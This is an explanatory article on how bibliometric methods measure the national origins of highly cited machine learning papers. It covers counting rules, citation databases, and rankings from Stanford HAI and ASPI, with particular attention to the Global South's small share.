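# Where highly cited machine learning research comes from, and the Global South's place in it

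## What counts as highly cited, and who counts as the Global South

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Researchers published about 258,000 English-language AI papers in computer science in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. A small share of these papers draws most of the attention. Studies of where those papers come from find that the United States, which once dominated the field, now shares the lead with China, while researchers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries together write only about one per cent of the papers at the leading conferences.

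Such findings rely on methods from bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of publications, authors and citations. The same papers can yield quite different national figures, depending on the database, the cut-off for "highly cited" and how the analyst divides credit among co-authors in different countries. Which countries the analyst includes in the Global South matters just as much. The term is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific.

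### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another paper. A high count means that many later authors mentioned the work. Each citation counts the same, whether they built on the work, borrowed its dataset, compared their own method with it or thought it was wrong.

Citations are a weak guide to correctness. *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026) reports that Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database, announced only in 2025 that it would stop counting citations to retracted articles towards its journal rankings. Clarivate also dropped 17 journals in June 2024 over suspected citation manipulation and editorial misconduct, after dropping more than 50 the year before.

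Citation counts partly reflect factors that have little to do with a paper's content. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) describes evidence that papers in languages other than English draw fewer citations, probably because many researchers cannot read them, and that papers with authors in several countries draw more. The studies it covers found that self-citation, where authors cite their own earlier work, has a very small effect at the level of whole countries.

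Citations also miss most of the work that goes into products, so a country can do well on citations and poorly on AI models, or the reverse. In 2025 companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed as notable, and universities working alone produced one. Yet universities accounted for 68 per cent of the AI papers with a known institution in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

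### Three meanings of "highly cited"

The oldest approach counts papers with citations above a fixed threshold. In Waltman's example, a research group has five papers with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. With a threshold of ten, the group has two highly cited papers, or 40 per cent of its output. The average of six citations per paper is less stable, because it falls to four without the top paper. Citation counts are so skewed that one famous paper can raise a whole university's average, so analysts often prefer to count papers above a threshold. However, a fixed threshold favours older papers, since a paper from 2015 has had a decade to collect citations, far longer than one from 2024.

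A top-100 list avoids that problem by ranking papers within a single year, as Stanford HAI does. Because the list stays the same length as the field grows, it becomes more selective. One hundred papers made up about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2013 and about one in 2,600 in 2024. Lists for recent years also change as citations come in. The measure is very coarse for small countries, which may have only one paper on the list or none.

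The top decile is the most-cited tenth of the papers from one year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2024), a think tank that tracks national strength in 64 technologies, uses this definition and concedes that it has limits as a measure of quality. The top decile of AI papers from 2024 would contain nearly 26,000 papers, so a country could have a respectable share of it and still have no papers in the top 100.

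The phrase "share of top-decile papers" is also ambiguous. It can mean the percentage of the world's top-decile papers that come from a country, which rises with the number of papers the country publishes, or the percentage of the country's own papers that reach the top decile, which does not. Suppose one country publishes 1,000 papers and 80 reach the top decile, while another publishes 100 and 15 do. The first country has more than five times as many highly cited papers, but only 8 per cent of its papers are highly cited, compared with 15 per cent of the second country's.

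Some sources also use the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a country's or researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Waltman's five-paper group has an h-index of three.

### Where the records come from

Web of Science is a selective subscription database. Clarivate's editors judge each journal against 28 criteria. The Core Collection covers 22,704 journals and, with books and conference proceedings, holds about 97 million records. It does not directly include preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or without formal publication.

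Selective databases have cleaner records, but they leave out many journals, many of them in developing countries. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado cite a survey of more than 25,000 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. About 80 per cent of them were in the Global South. Web of Science indexed 1.2 per cent of the journals in the survey, and OpenAlex indexed 63.8 per cent.

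OpenAlex is a free database that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022. It held about 260 million records at the end of 2024 and takes in almost anything, including preprints. As a result, it includes some predatory journals, which charge authors and do little real reviewing. A check of 400 journals from a list of predatory titles found 36.5 per cent of them in OpenAlex. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024), a study conducted with the OpenAlex team, concluded that the database contains essentially everything in Scopus, the main commercial rival of Web of Science, and can be reliable for some purposes, especially country comparisons.

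That verdict needs some qualification for machine learning, because OpenAlex often lacks the fields that a country ranking depends on. In Stanford HAI's data, 39 per cent of the AI papers of 2024 have no known country. China's share of all AI papers that year was 17.8 per cent, but its share of the papers with a known country was about 29 per cent. The larger figure is the better estimate only if the gaps fall evenly across countries, and Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report that they do not. Reference lists are also incomplete. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database's strengths and limits, reports that 64 per cent of the database's records list no references, and that references to works outside the database are lost. A record without references adds nothing to any other paper's citation count. The gaps are smaller for recent journal articles that the commercial databases also hold.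 For these, the average number of usable references per article is about the same in OpenAlex as in the commercial databases.

Conference proceedings are the third main source, and probably the most important for machine learning. A computer science conference paper goes through competitive peer review and is often the final publication, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. The leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and authors usually post the same papers on arXiv, a free preprint server. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared at NeurIPS and on arXiv but never in a journal.

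Journal-only data therefore leave out much of the field's best work. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 AI papers in journals, 62,000 in conference proceedings and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv. A journal-only count would miss roughly half of these papers and the citations they make, so even a journal article often cited in conference papers would look less influential than it is.

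Adding proceedings to a database does not fully fix this. Waltman found very little research on how well the databases cover conferences, and the one detailed study of Web of Science he cites found gaps in its coverage of important ones. That was in 2015, and coverage may have improved. Work that appears at a conference and again in a journal is also counted twice, which raises the number of papers and tends to lower the citations per paper. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found that many computer science conference and journal names in OpenAlex were missing or muddled.

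Some researchers take papers directly from conferences instead. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of seven AI conferences, took the titles of 60,406 papers from the official proceedings and looked up their citations in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for papers, which had 99.3 per cent of them. Citations are fairly easy to find for conference papers, but countries are harder because many records don't list an institution. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the share of papers in one large collection that list any institution: 74 per cent for NeurIPS, 70 per cent for ICML, 35 per cent for ACL (the main conference on language processing) and 17 per cent for the robotics conference ICRA. Its institution rankings use only conferences above 50 per cent.

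Even a complete affiliation shows only where a researcher works, so someone from Lagos who works in Toronto counts for Canada. Stanford HAI uses data from OpenAlex, which sometimes infers an author's affiliation from their other recent papers rather than from the paper itself.

### Dividing one paper between countries

Most influential papers have several authors, often in more than one country. For example, a paper might have two American authors and one Chinese author, each with one affiliation, at three different institutions.

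Whole counting, which Stanford HAI uses, gives every country on a paper one full credit. A paper with two authors in the United States and one in China therefore produces two credits, one for each country. Fractional counting splits a single credit between the countries. If each author carries a third of it, the United States gets two thirds and China gets one third.

If one of the American authors lists a second affiliation, at a university in Kenya, whole counting gives Kenya a full paper. Under fractional counting, Kenya's share depends on how the credit is divided. ASPI divides it among the authors and then divides each author's share among their affiliations, so Kenya gets half of that author's third. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit equally among the distinct affiliations on the paper,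 regardless of the number of authors.

| Affiliations on the paper | Counting rule | United States | China | Kenya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Whole | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three | Fractional, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Four | Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four | Fractional, by author and then affiliation (ASPI) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Four | Fractional, by distinct affiliation (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

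In the last row, China's credit falls from a third to a quarter, although nothing about the Chinese author has changed. Under the affiliation rule, if the two Americans worked at the same university and nobody had a second post, the paper would have only two distinct affiliations, so the United States and China would each get half the credit.

Waltman treats whole counting as a measure of participation and fractional counting as a measure of contribution. Most of the studies in his review that compare the methods favor fractional counting, mainly because its totals sum to the actual number of papers. The two methods give especially different results for countries whose researchers tend to join big foreign-led teams. If one of a paper's twenty authors is Kenyan, Kenya gets credit for a whole paper under whole counting and a twentieth of a paper under fractional counting. A rise in whole-counted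 papers from such a country may reflect more collaboration, more research of its own, or both.

### Shares and concentration

A country's share is its credits divided by a total, which should be stated. Suppose 100 papers generate 130 whole credits, and American authors appear on 50 of the papers. The United States is on 50 per cent of the papers but has 38 per cent of the whole credits. If fractional counting gives it 42 credits out of 100, its share is 42 per cent. Shares of papers under whole counting can add up to more than 100 per cent across countries, so they are unsuitable for a pie chart.

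The Gini coefficient describes how unequal the whole distribution is, from 0 when every country has the same amount to nearly 1 when one country has everything. To compute it, take the difference between every pair of countries, average those differences (counting each country's zero difference from itself), and divide by twice the mean. In symbols, for n countries with x₁ to xₙ papers and a mean of m:

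G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n²m)

If four countries have 25 papers each, their Gini coefficient is 0. If they have 70, 20, 10 and 0 papers, it is 440/800, or 0.55. If one country has all 100 papers, it is 0.75, the maximum for four countries. The maximum for 200 countries is 0.995.

Leaving out the country with no papers lowers the Gini from 0.55 to 0.40 for the remaining three, even though nobody's research has changed. Many developing countries have no papers at the leading conferences, so a dataset built from author affiliations omits them. A Gini computed from such a dataset will understate world inequality unless somebody adds the missing countries with a count of zero.

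Neither the Gini nor the share of the top two countries shows which country leads. Suppose country A has 50 per cent of highly cited papers, B has 20, and three others have 10 each. Later A and B have 35 each, and later still A has 20 and B has 50. The Gini goes from 0.36 to 0.30 and back to 0.36, and the top two hold 70 per cent throughout, although B has replaced A as the leader. The three smaller countries' shares stay the same.

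### Which countries are the South

Global South began as a political term. Carl Oglesby, an American activist, apparently coined it in 1969, in an essay on the Vietnam War, for countries he saw as dominated by the North (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). It has never had an official list of members, so analysts use lists that other organizations drew up for other purposes.

The Global South is usually defined as the United Nations grouping of developing economies. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists these in its *Country classification* as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The group therefore includes China, Singapore and the Gulf states. The UN lets each state decide whether it belongs to the developing group, and the results can look odd. The French development agency, AFD, points out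 in *Beyond “dichotomania”* (2025) that Singapore, with one of the highest levels of human development in the world, counts as developing while Ukraine does not.

The World Bank sorts economies by income alone. Each July it places them in four groups by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. The lines for 2025 incomes, as Our World in Data gives them, are:

| Income group | Income per person, 2025 |
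|---|---|
| Low | up to $1,175 |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | above $14,375 |

China is still upper-middle-income and India lower-middle-income in the World Bank's 2026 groups, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary, *Mapped*. The Gulf monarchies are high-income. A paper from a university in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia therefore counts as Southern on the UN list but is grouped with papers from Stanford and Oxford on the World Bank's.

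Regional lists are a third option, but a poor substitute for the other two. The World Bank's regions, which Stanford HAI uses, include economies at all income levels. East Asia and the Pacific groups China with Japan, South Korea and Australia. Sub-Saharan Africa is much closer to what most people mean by the South, but it is only one part of it.

Including China in the Global South affects any total more than including any other country, but its diplomatic position is ambiguous. *What Is the Global South?*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, says China likes to describe itself as a developing country with a leading role in the Global South, while Arab News reported that China was missing from a list of 125 nations that had identified themselves as part of the group. Statisticians have long recognized the difficulty, and in 2018 UNCTAD was maintaining a separate group called "Developing economies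 excluding China".

The invented figures below show why. They give the origin of 1,000 highly cited papers in each of two years, under fractional counting.

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 850 | 600 |
| China | 50 | 350 |
| All other developing countries | 100 | 50 |
| **South with China** | **15%** | **40%** |
| **South without China** | **10%** | **5%** |

The South's share has nearly tripled if China is included, but halved if China is excluded. Removing China's papers from the total as well, which leaves only developed countries and the other developing ones, makes the fall smaller, from 10.5 to 7.7 per cent.

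Grouping countries by income has its own problem, because countries move between groups. China rose from lower-middle to upper-middle income around 2010. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues assign each country the income group it had in the year a paper was published. In their NeurIPS data, the lower-middle group fell from 10.8 papers in 2009 to 3.8 in 2010, while the upper-middle group rose from 0.4 to 9.4. They don't give a cause, but the timing fits China's change of group far better than a sudden collapse of research in poorer countries.

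Countries often move between income groups. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six moves for July 2026. Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia went from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo went from low to lower-middle. Not all of these moves were due to economic growth. A revision of Jordan's national accounts raised the measured size of its economy by nearly 10 per cent, and Togo moved up mainly because a census found fewer people than expected.

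This biases any long series for the poorer groups. Countries that grow richer leave these groups, usually while their universities are expanding, and the countries that remain are those that have not yet grown as much. Some of the apparent stagnation of low-income and lower-middle-income countries must come from this sorting. An analyst can avoid it by assigning countries to groups as of a single year, but the year chosen then determines which group gets China's whole record since the 1980s.

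## Rankings of the most-cited papers

The most direct way to find out where influential machine learning papers come from is to list the most-cited ones and look up where their authors worked. The United States is far ahead in two lists of journal articles that run to the end of 2022. In yearly lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers, its lead over China shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024. India is the only country in South Asia, Africa or Latin America that comes near the top of any of these rankings.

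### Articles with at least 100 citations

*A Comprehensive Study of Groundbreaking Machine Learning Research* (Ezugwu, Greeff and Ho, 2023) covers 4,139 articles that had at least 100 citations by the end of 2022. The oldest is Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on a program that learned to play checkers. Ezugwu, Greeff and Ho searched the journal index of Web of Science for papers with "machine learning" in the title, abstract or keywords, including variants and typing errors such as "machine learned" and "maching learning". They excluded reviews, editorials and other document types.

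All but seven of the articles list an affiliation, and their authors worked in 102 countries. The United States is listed on 1,932 articles (47 per cent), followed by China with 753 (18 per cent), the United Kingdom with 549 and Germany with 402. India, in 13th place with 138, is the only lower-middle-income country in the top 15. Egypt is the highest-ranked African country, in 35th place with 25 articles (0.6 per cent).

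These are whole counts. Ezugwu and colleagues also counted articles by the country of the first author, who in this field has usually done most of the work. That count lowers the United States' share to 34 per cent and China's to 14 per cent. India's share falls from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent, but its rank rises to joint eighth because countries such as France and the Netherlands have a larger proportion of papers with first authors from elsewhere. India ranks sixth for articles with no foreign co-author.

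Authors in 58 countries wrote at least one highly cited article without foreign co-authors. Another 44 countries appear on the list only through joint papers. The study doesn't name the 44, so it is unclear how many are developing countries.

Among institutions, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has 127 articles, Stanford University 126, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 107, Harvard University 85 and the University of California, Berkeley, 77. The Chinese Academy is a network of about a hundred research institutes, so it isn't really comparable with a single university. Eight of the 15 leading institutions are American, three are British and two are Chinese, with one each in Canada and Singapore. MIT has five times as many articles as all of Egypt. The most productive African universities are Zagazig and Cairo in Egypt and KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, which share 360th place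 with six articles each.

The study also ranks countries by average citations per article, but that ranking is much less informative. France comes first among the 15 leading countries, with an average of 453, and Japan second with 442. Both have authors on the most-cited article in the set, which introduced scikit-learn, a free machine learning library for Python, and had 29,958 citations. Without that article, France's average would be about 297 and Japan's about 206.

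### Articles with at least 1,000 citations

*Classical Machine Learning* (Ezugwu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar search with a threshold ten times as high. It identifies 124 "classic" articles, those with 1,000 or more citations.

The United States contributed to 79 of these classics, or 64 per cent. Germany has 16, Canada and the United Kingdom 15 each, and France and China ten each (8.1 per cent). Only 11 countries have five or more, and none is in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. MIT and Stanford lead the institutions with eight each. Seven of the top ten institutions are American, and the other three are the universities of Melbourne, Toronto and Granada.

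The table compares the two journal lists with the top 100 AI papers of 2024, which Stanford HAI compiled from a different database. Each figure is the percentage of papers with at least one author in the country.

| Country | 100 or more citations | 1,000 or more citations | Top 100 of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 64 | 46 |
| China | 18 | 8.1 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 12 | 9 |
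| Germany | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Canada | 7.3 | 12 | 5 |
| Australia | 5.9 | 7.3 | 14 |
| India | 3.3 | under 4 | 4 |
| Singapore | 3.0 | under 4 | 6 |

China's figures include Hong Kong in the two journal lists but not in the top 100.

Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 citations adds 17 points to the American share and cuts China's by more than half. One explanation is that American researchers wrote an unusually large share of the very best-known work. Another is that papers need time to collect 1,000 citations, so the higher threshold favors work from years when China published much less. Both are probably true, but the lists don't show how much each contributes. China's 8.1 per cent also represents only ten articles, and two more would have raised it to 9.7 per cent.

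Ezugwu and colleagues blame the Global South's weak showing on unreliable electricity, expensive imported computers, restrictive rules on access to data and a shortage of trained researchers. These causes are plausible, but no one can test them by counting citations.

### What a journal search finds and misses

A search for "machine learning" in a journal index finds a lot of work that isn't mainly about machine learning. Only 22 per cent of the 4,139 articles have the phrase in their titles, and only 22 per cent appeared in journals that Web of Science classes under artificial intelligence. Three of the ten most-cited articles belong to other fields: one is about modelling where species live, one about radios that adapt to their surroundings, and one about a way to find variants in DNA sequences.

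The ten institutions with the most classics include the University of California, San Francisco, which teaches only health sciences, and Massachusetts General Hospital. A country with strong medical or environmental research can therefore rank high without doing much work on machine learning methods.

The search also misses much of the field's central work. Both studies used a journal index, although they describe their data as covering conferences too. About 4 per cent of the articles with 100 or more citations are also labelled as proceedings papers. Neither list could have included the NeurIPS paper that introduced the transformer, however often it was cited. Both lists would also leave out a journal article on neural networks if its title, abstract and keywords never used the phrase "machine learning".

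Leaving out reviews also excludes a 1998 paper by LeCun and three co-authors on neural networks that read handwriting. Web of Science classifies it as a review, although it is one of the best-known pieces of original research in the field. It had 24,111 citations by the end of 2022 and would have been third on the list of articles.

The exact effect of these gaps on the national shares is unclear, but they probably don't leave out much highly cited work by researchers in poorer countries. Researchers in India alone contributed to 3.3 per cent of the articles with 100 or more citations, whereas those in all low-income and lower-middle-income countries together write about one per cent of the papers at the leading conferences. The counting rules account for some of that difference, but a list that included conference papers would most likely still give poorer countries a smaller share than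 the journal lists do.

### The advantage of older papers

Both journal lists use a fixed citation threshold, which favors older papers. In the list with the lower threshold, the number of articles peaks at 575 for 2018 and then falls. Machine learning kept growing after 2018, so the fall is mostly because newer articles have had less time to be cited. Both lists are therefore of little use for studying the years in which China's output grew most.

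The classics show how much the choice of period matters. Ezugwu and colleagues ranked each article by its total citations and again by its citations in 2022 alone:

| Article | Total citations | Rank by total | Citations in 2022 | Rank in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests (Breiman, 2001) | 15,074 | 4 | 4,817 | 2 |
| LIBSVM, a software library (Chang and Lin, 2011) | 23,980 | 2 | 1,023 | 12 |
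| Cognitive radio (Haykin, 2005) | 7,672 | 9 | 130 | 97 |
| Survey of graph neural networks (Wu and colleagues, 2021) | 2,356 | 33 | 1,214 | 9 |

Cognitive radio is in the top ten of all time, but researchers hardly cited it in 2022. The survey of graph neural networks, which are models for data such as social networks and molecules, got more than half of its citations that year. Random forests, a paper on a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, was more than 20 years old but still had the second-highest count for 2022. Neither study ranks countries by recent citations, so it is unclear from them how much China would have gained in such a ranking.

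The citation totals are also inexact. Both studies count citations up to the end of 2022, a measure they describe as unaffected by changes to the database. But one gives LIBSVM 25,550 citations and random forests 14,127, while the other gives them 23,980 and 15,074. Differences of 6 or 7 per cent don't matter for the American lead, but they could move an article above or below the threshold, which could change the rank of a country with very few articles.

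### The 100 most-cited AI papers of each year

Stanford HAI's yearly lists mostly avoid this age problem. They draw on OpenAlex, so they include conference papers and preprints as well as journal articles. They cover all of AI, of which machine learning is the largest topic.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

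The 2024 chart continues with Hong Kong (15 papers), Australia (14), the United Kingdom (nine), Germany (eight), Switzerland (seven), Singapore (six), Canada (five) and India (four). India produced 7.6 per cent of all AI papers that year, so its share of the top 100 was smaller than its share of the total. The chart shows ten places, none in Africa or Latin America. If these are the ten with the most papers, no other country had more than four.

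The ten counts add up to 155, more than the 100 papers on the list, because Stanford HAI uses whole counting and many of the papers have authors in more than one country.

Whole counting also makes China's recent rise harder to interpret. A chart in the Japanese bank MUFG's *AI Driving Tech Research Leadership and Innovation* (2025), taken from the previous edition of the AI Index, shows 50 papers for the United States and 34 for China. The newer edition has the same figures for 2023. The ten leading places on the older chart have 127 credits in total, compared with 155 for 2024, so the papers in the 2024 list seem to have authors in more countries on average, which raises many national counts at once. China's share of the ten leaders' credits was 26.8 per cent in 2023 and 26.5 per cent in 2024, while the American share fell from 39 to 30 per cent. The American decline therefore looks better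 supported than the Chinese rise, at least for the latest year.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) redraws the 2024 chart with Hong Kong's 15 papers added to China's 41, which puts China first with 56. This total counts any paper with authors in both places twice, so the correct figure could be as low as 41. China would still be ahead of the United States if at least six of Hong Kong's 15 papers had no mainland author.

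Counts for countries with few papers vary widely from year to year. Australia had six papers in 2021, two in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Australian research is unlikely to have become seven times as influential in a year, and India's count of four calls for the same caution.

The most recent lists are also provisional, since citations are still coming in. Yet the American and Chinese counts for 2023 are the same in both editions, so either the changes cancelled out or the older list was not updated. If each list is final when it first appears, papers from every year had a similar amount of time to collect citations, which makes the trend fairer. But the lists would then favor papers that are cited soon after publication and omit those whose influence builds slowly.

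Another set of lists gives some support for the earlier years. *Must read*, by Zeta Alpha, a company that sells a research search engine, covers the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2020, 2021 and 2022, which the company's staff checked by hand. The United States was the leading country and Google the leading organization.

### Universities and companies in the top 100

Stanford University and Google led the 2024 list with seven papers each, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft with five each. Of the 15 organizations Stanford HAI charts across the four years, six are in mainland China, five in the United States, three in Hong Kong and one in Singapore. The most-cited research is therefore concentrated in a few institutions as well as a few countries, and a Southern country without one of those institutions is unlikely to rank high.

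Universities produced the most top-100 papers every year. Companies working without outside partners produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers because its count includes papers written with universities.

This decline came while companies were producing a growing share of notable AI models. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the decline, but secrecy is a likely cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or parameter counts of several of their most resource-intensive systems, and papers that companies don't publish can't be cited. Since most leading AI companies are American, some of the American decline in the top 100 may come from companies publishing less rather than doing less research.

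### How the cut-off favors one leader or the other

A few very famous results can raise a country's rank in a list of 100 papers, while the amount it publishes matters more in longer lists. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on emerging technologies, counts 459,932 English-language AI articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, about 76 per cent more than the 261,681 with American authors. The American articles average 33.9 citations each, about 52 per cent more than the Chinese average of 22.3.

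Age again explains part of the difference in citations. China's yearly output grew by 119 per cent over the period and America's by 35 per cent, so the Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. The gap would probably be smaller among articles from the same year.

The United States leads in the top 100, but China publishes so many more articles that it can lead on a broader measure. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* uses OpenAlex to compare the two countries' shares of the most-cited tenth of AI articles, stopping at 2022 so that every article has had three years to collect citations. China has already overtaken the United States by that measure.

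## Shares of the most-cited tenth of papers

The best-known ranking of this broader kind is ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, a website that compares countries by their share of the most-cited tenth of papers in dozens of technologies. In machine learning, ASPI credits China with 36.5 per cent of these papers from 2019 to 2023 and the United States with 15.4 per cent. India came third with 5.4 per cent and Iran eighth with 2.3 per cent. Most of China's lead comes from publishing more papers, and Chinese researchers often citing one another probably adds to it.

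### How ASPI counts

As Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024) explain in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, the method has four main steps:

1. ASPI searches the Web of Science Core Collection for papers on machine learning. It keeps journal articles and conference papers, and drops retracted papers, letters and book reviews. For 2003 to 2023 this gave 953,699 papers.
2. It keeps the top decile of each year. Papers tied at the cut-off also stay in, which makes the "tenth" 10.8 per cent of the total, or 103,150 papers.
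3. It divides the credit for each paper fractionally, by author and then by affiliation.
4. It adds up each country's credits over five years and divides them by the world total.

The five-year window evens out lucky years, but later years count for more because the field is growing. The number of machine learning papers in the top decile ranged from 845 to 18,778 a year. A country whose share is rising therefore scores higher than it would in a simple average of its five yearly shares.

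ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can tailor papers to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking which papers it counts as machine learning.

Across all 64 technologies, 99.97 per cent of the highly cited papers are in English. Chinese-language journals therefore add almost nothing to China's share, and almost none of the papers counted are in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

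### More papers or better-cited papers

The table shows, for the ten leading countries in 2019–2023, each country's share of the most-cited tenth of papers divided by its share of all papers. This ratio separates how well a country's papers are cited from how much it publishes.

| Country | Share of top-decile papers (%) | Share of all papers (%) | Ratio | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36.5 | 32.0 | 1.14 | 235 |
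| United States | 15.4 | 14.8 | 1.04 | 248 |
| India | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.86 | 103 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.16 | 118 |
| South Korea | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.82 | 113 |
| Germany | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.79 | 124 |
| Australia | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.47 | 109 |
| Iran | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 85 or less |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 102 |
| Italy | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 85 |

A ratio of 1 means a country's papers reach the top decile as often as the world average. China's ratio is 36.5/32.0, or 1.14, so its papers reach the top decile 14 per cent more often than average. If the top decile contained exactly a tenth of all papers, it would include about 11 per cent of Chinese papers, 10 per cent of American papers, 9 per cent of Indian papers and 14 per cent of Iranian papers.

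China leads the United States in top-decile papers mainly because it publishes more. Its share of top-decile papers is 2.4 times the American share, and its share of all papers is 2.2 times the American share. India's third place is also due to volume, since its papers are slightly less likely than average to reach the top decile.

Iran, by contrast, has few papers but a high ratio. Rounding makes the exact ratio uncertain, but it is at least 1.36, well above the American figure. This doesn't show that Iranian papers are better than American ones, because the ratio also depends on which topics a country works on and who cites its papers. Iranian researchers cite each other unusually often.

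The United States still leads on the h-index, by 248 to 235, which means, roughly, that 248 American papers had at least 248 citations each. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) describes a race as "too close to call" when one of the two leading countries is ahead on the h-index and the other on share of the top decile. By that rule, machine learning was too close to call in 2019–2023, even though China had more than twice the American share of the top decile.

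The two results are compatible, because the h-index leaves out the many well-cited papers with fewer than about 240 citations. It also depends mainly on papers three to five years old, as Gaida and colleagues note, so it is slow to reflect recent growth. India drops from third place to seventh on the h-index, Iran leaves the top ten, and Singapore enters it in ninth place.

The Global South's share of the most-cited tenth of papers depends heavily on whether China is included. China, India and Iran together have 44.2 per cent, while India and Iran alone have 7.7 per cent. Other developing countries have part of the 24 per cent that belongs to countries outside the top ten. ASPI's chart of all machine learning papers names the 28 countries with the most output. Brazil, with 1.3 per cent of the papers, is the only one in Latin America, and Egypt, with 0.5 per cent, is the only one in Africa.

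### From 2003 to the 2026 update

In 2003–2007 the United States led in 60 of ASPI's 64 technologies and China in three. China passed the United States in the yearly number of top-decile machine learning papers in 2017. Wong Leung and colleagues took that date from a five-year moving average, so it could be wrong by a year or so. China also leads over the whole period from 2003 to 2023, but recent years dominate that total, and the largest year accounts for 18 per cent of it.

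Iran has climbed too, from 17th place in machine learning in 2003–2007 to eighth in 2019–2023.

ASPI has since given machine learning a "high" rating for technology monopoly risk. A high rating requires the leading country both to produce at least three times as many papers in the most-cited tenth as the runner-up and to have at least eight of the ten leading institutions. A medium rating requires both at least twice the runner-up's output and at least five of the ten institutions.

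| Years | China (%) | United States (%) | India (%) | China's lead over the runner-up | Top-ten institutions in China | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 33.2 | 17.9 | 4.9 | 1.85 times | 7 | Low |
| 2019–2023 | 36.5 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 times | 9 | Medium |
| 2021–2025 | – | – | – | At least 3 times | At least 8 | High |

The last row comes from *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, that announced the new rating on 31 March 2026. The article gives the rating but no country shares for machine learning, so the entries for the lead and the institutions are what the rule requires for that rating.

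The rise from seven Chinese institutions to nine between the first two rows may come partly from changes in ASPI's method. In 2024, ASPI revised its search terms and began to count each campus of the University of California separately. Counting them separately makes it harder for any one campus to place in the top ten. ASPI still counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with its many institutes, as one institution.

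"Monopoly" is also a strong word for a lead in published research, since researchers elsewhere can read the papers and build on them. ASPI argues that a country with most of the best research and institutions is more likely to make the next breakthrough and then control its applications. That is plausible, but the rating measures only the concentration of papers. Wong Leung and colleagues point out that treating the European Union as one country can also change the rating, because the runner-up may then be much larger.

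The wording reflects ASPI's core aim of providing the Australian government with ideas on defence, security and strategic policy. The US State Department helped pay to build the tracker, and the Australian government paid for part of the 2024 update. Gaida and colleagues describe their results as a wake-up call for democratic countries and make 23 policy recommendations.

This affects which results ASPI emphasizes, but it doesn't make the counts wrong. Poleg's separate count also found China ahead in the top decile of AI papers. ASPI's tracker is far more useful to readers interested in the rivalry between China and the West than to those interested in countries with small research systems.

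### Has India passed the United States?

India now ranks ahead of the United States in 16 of the 74 technologies ASPI tracks, according to The Strategist. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), also in The Strategist, put the number at five in the previous update, for 2020–2024. Neither article says whether machine learning is one of them. ASPI sells access to its updated country rankings, and the newest machine learning shares it has made public cover 2019–2023.

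India was ten percentage points behind the United States in those years, so it probably hasn't caught up. Between 2018–2022 and 2019–2023, the American share fell by 2.5 points and India's rose by 0.5. At that pace, after two more years, the United States would have about 10.3 per cent in 2021–2025 and India about 6.5. China would have 43 per cent, more than enough for the high rating. This projection is rough, especially because the revised search terms may account for some of the earlier change.

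### Why the rankings disagree

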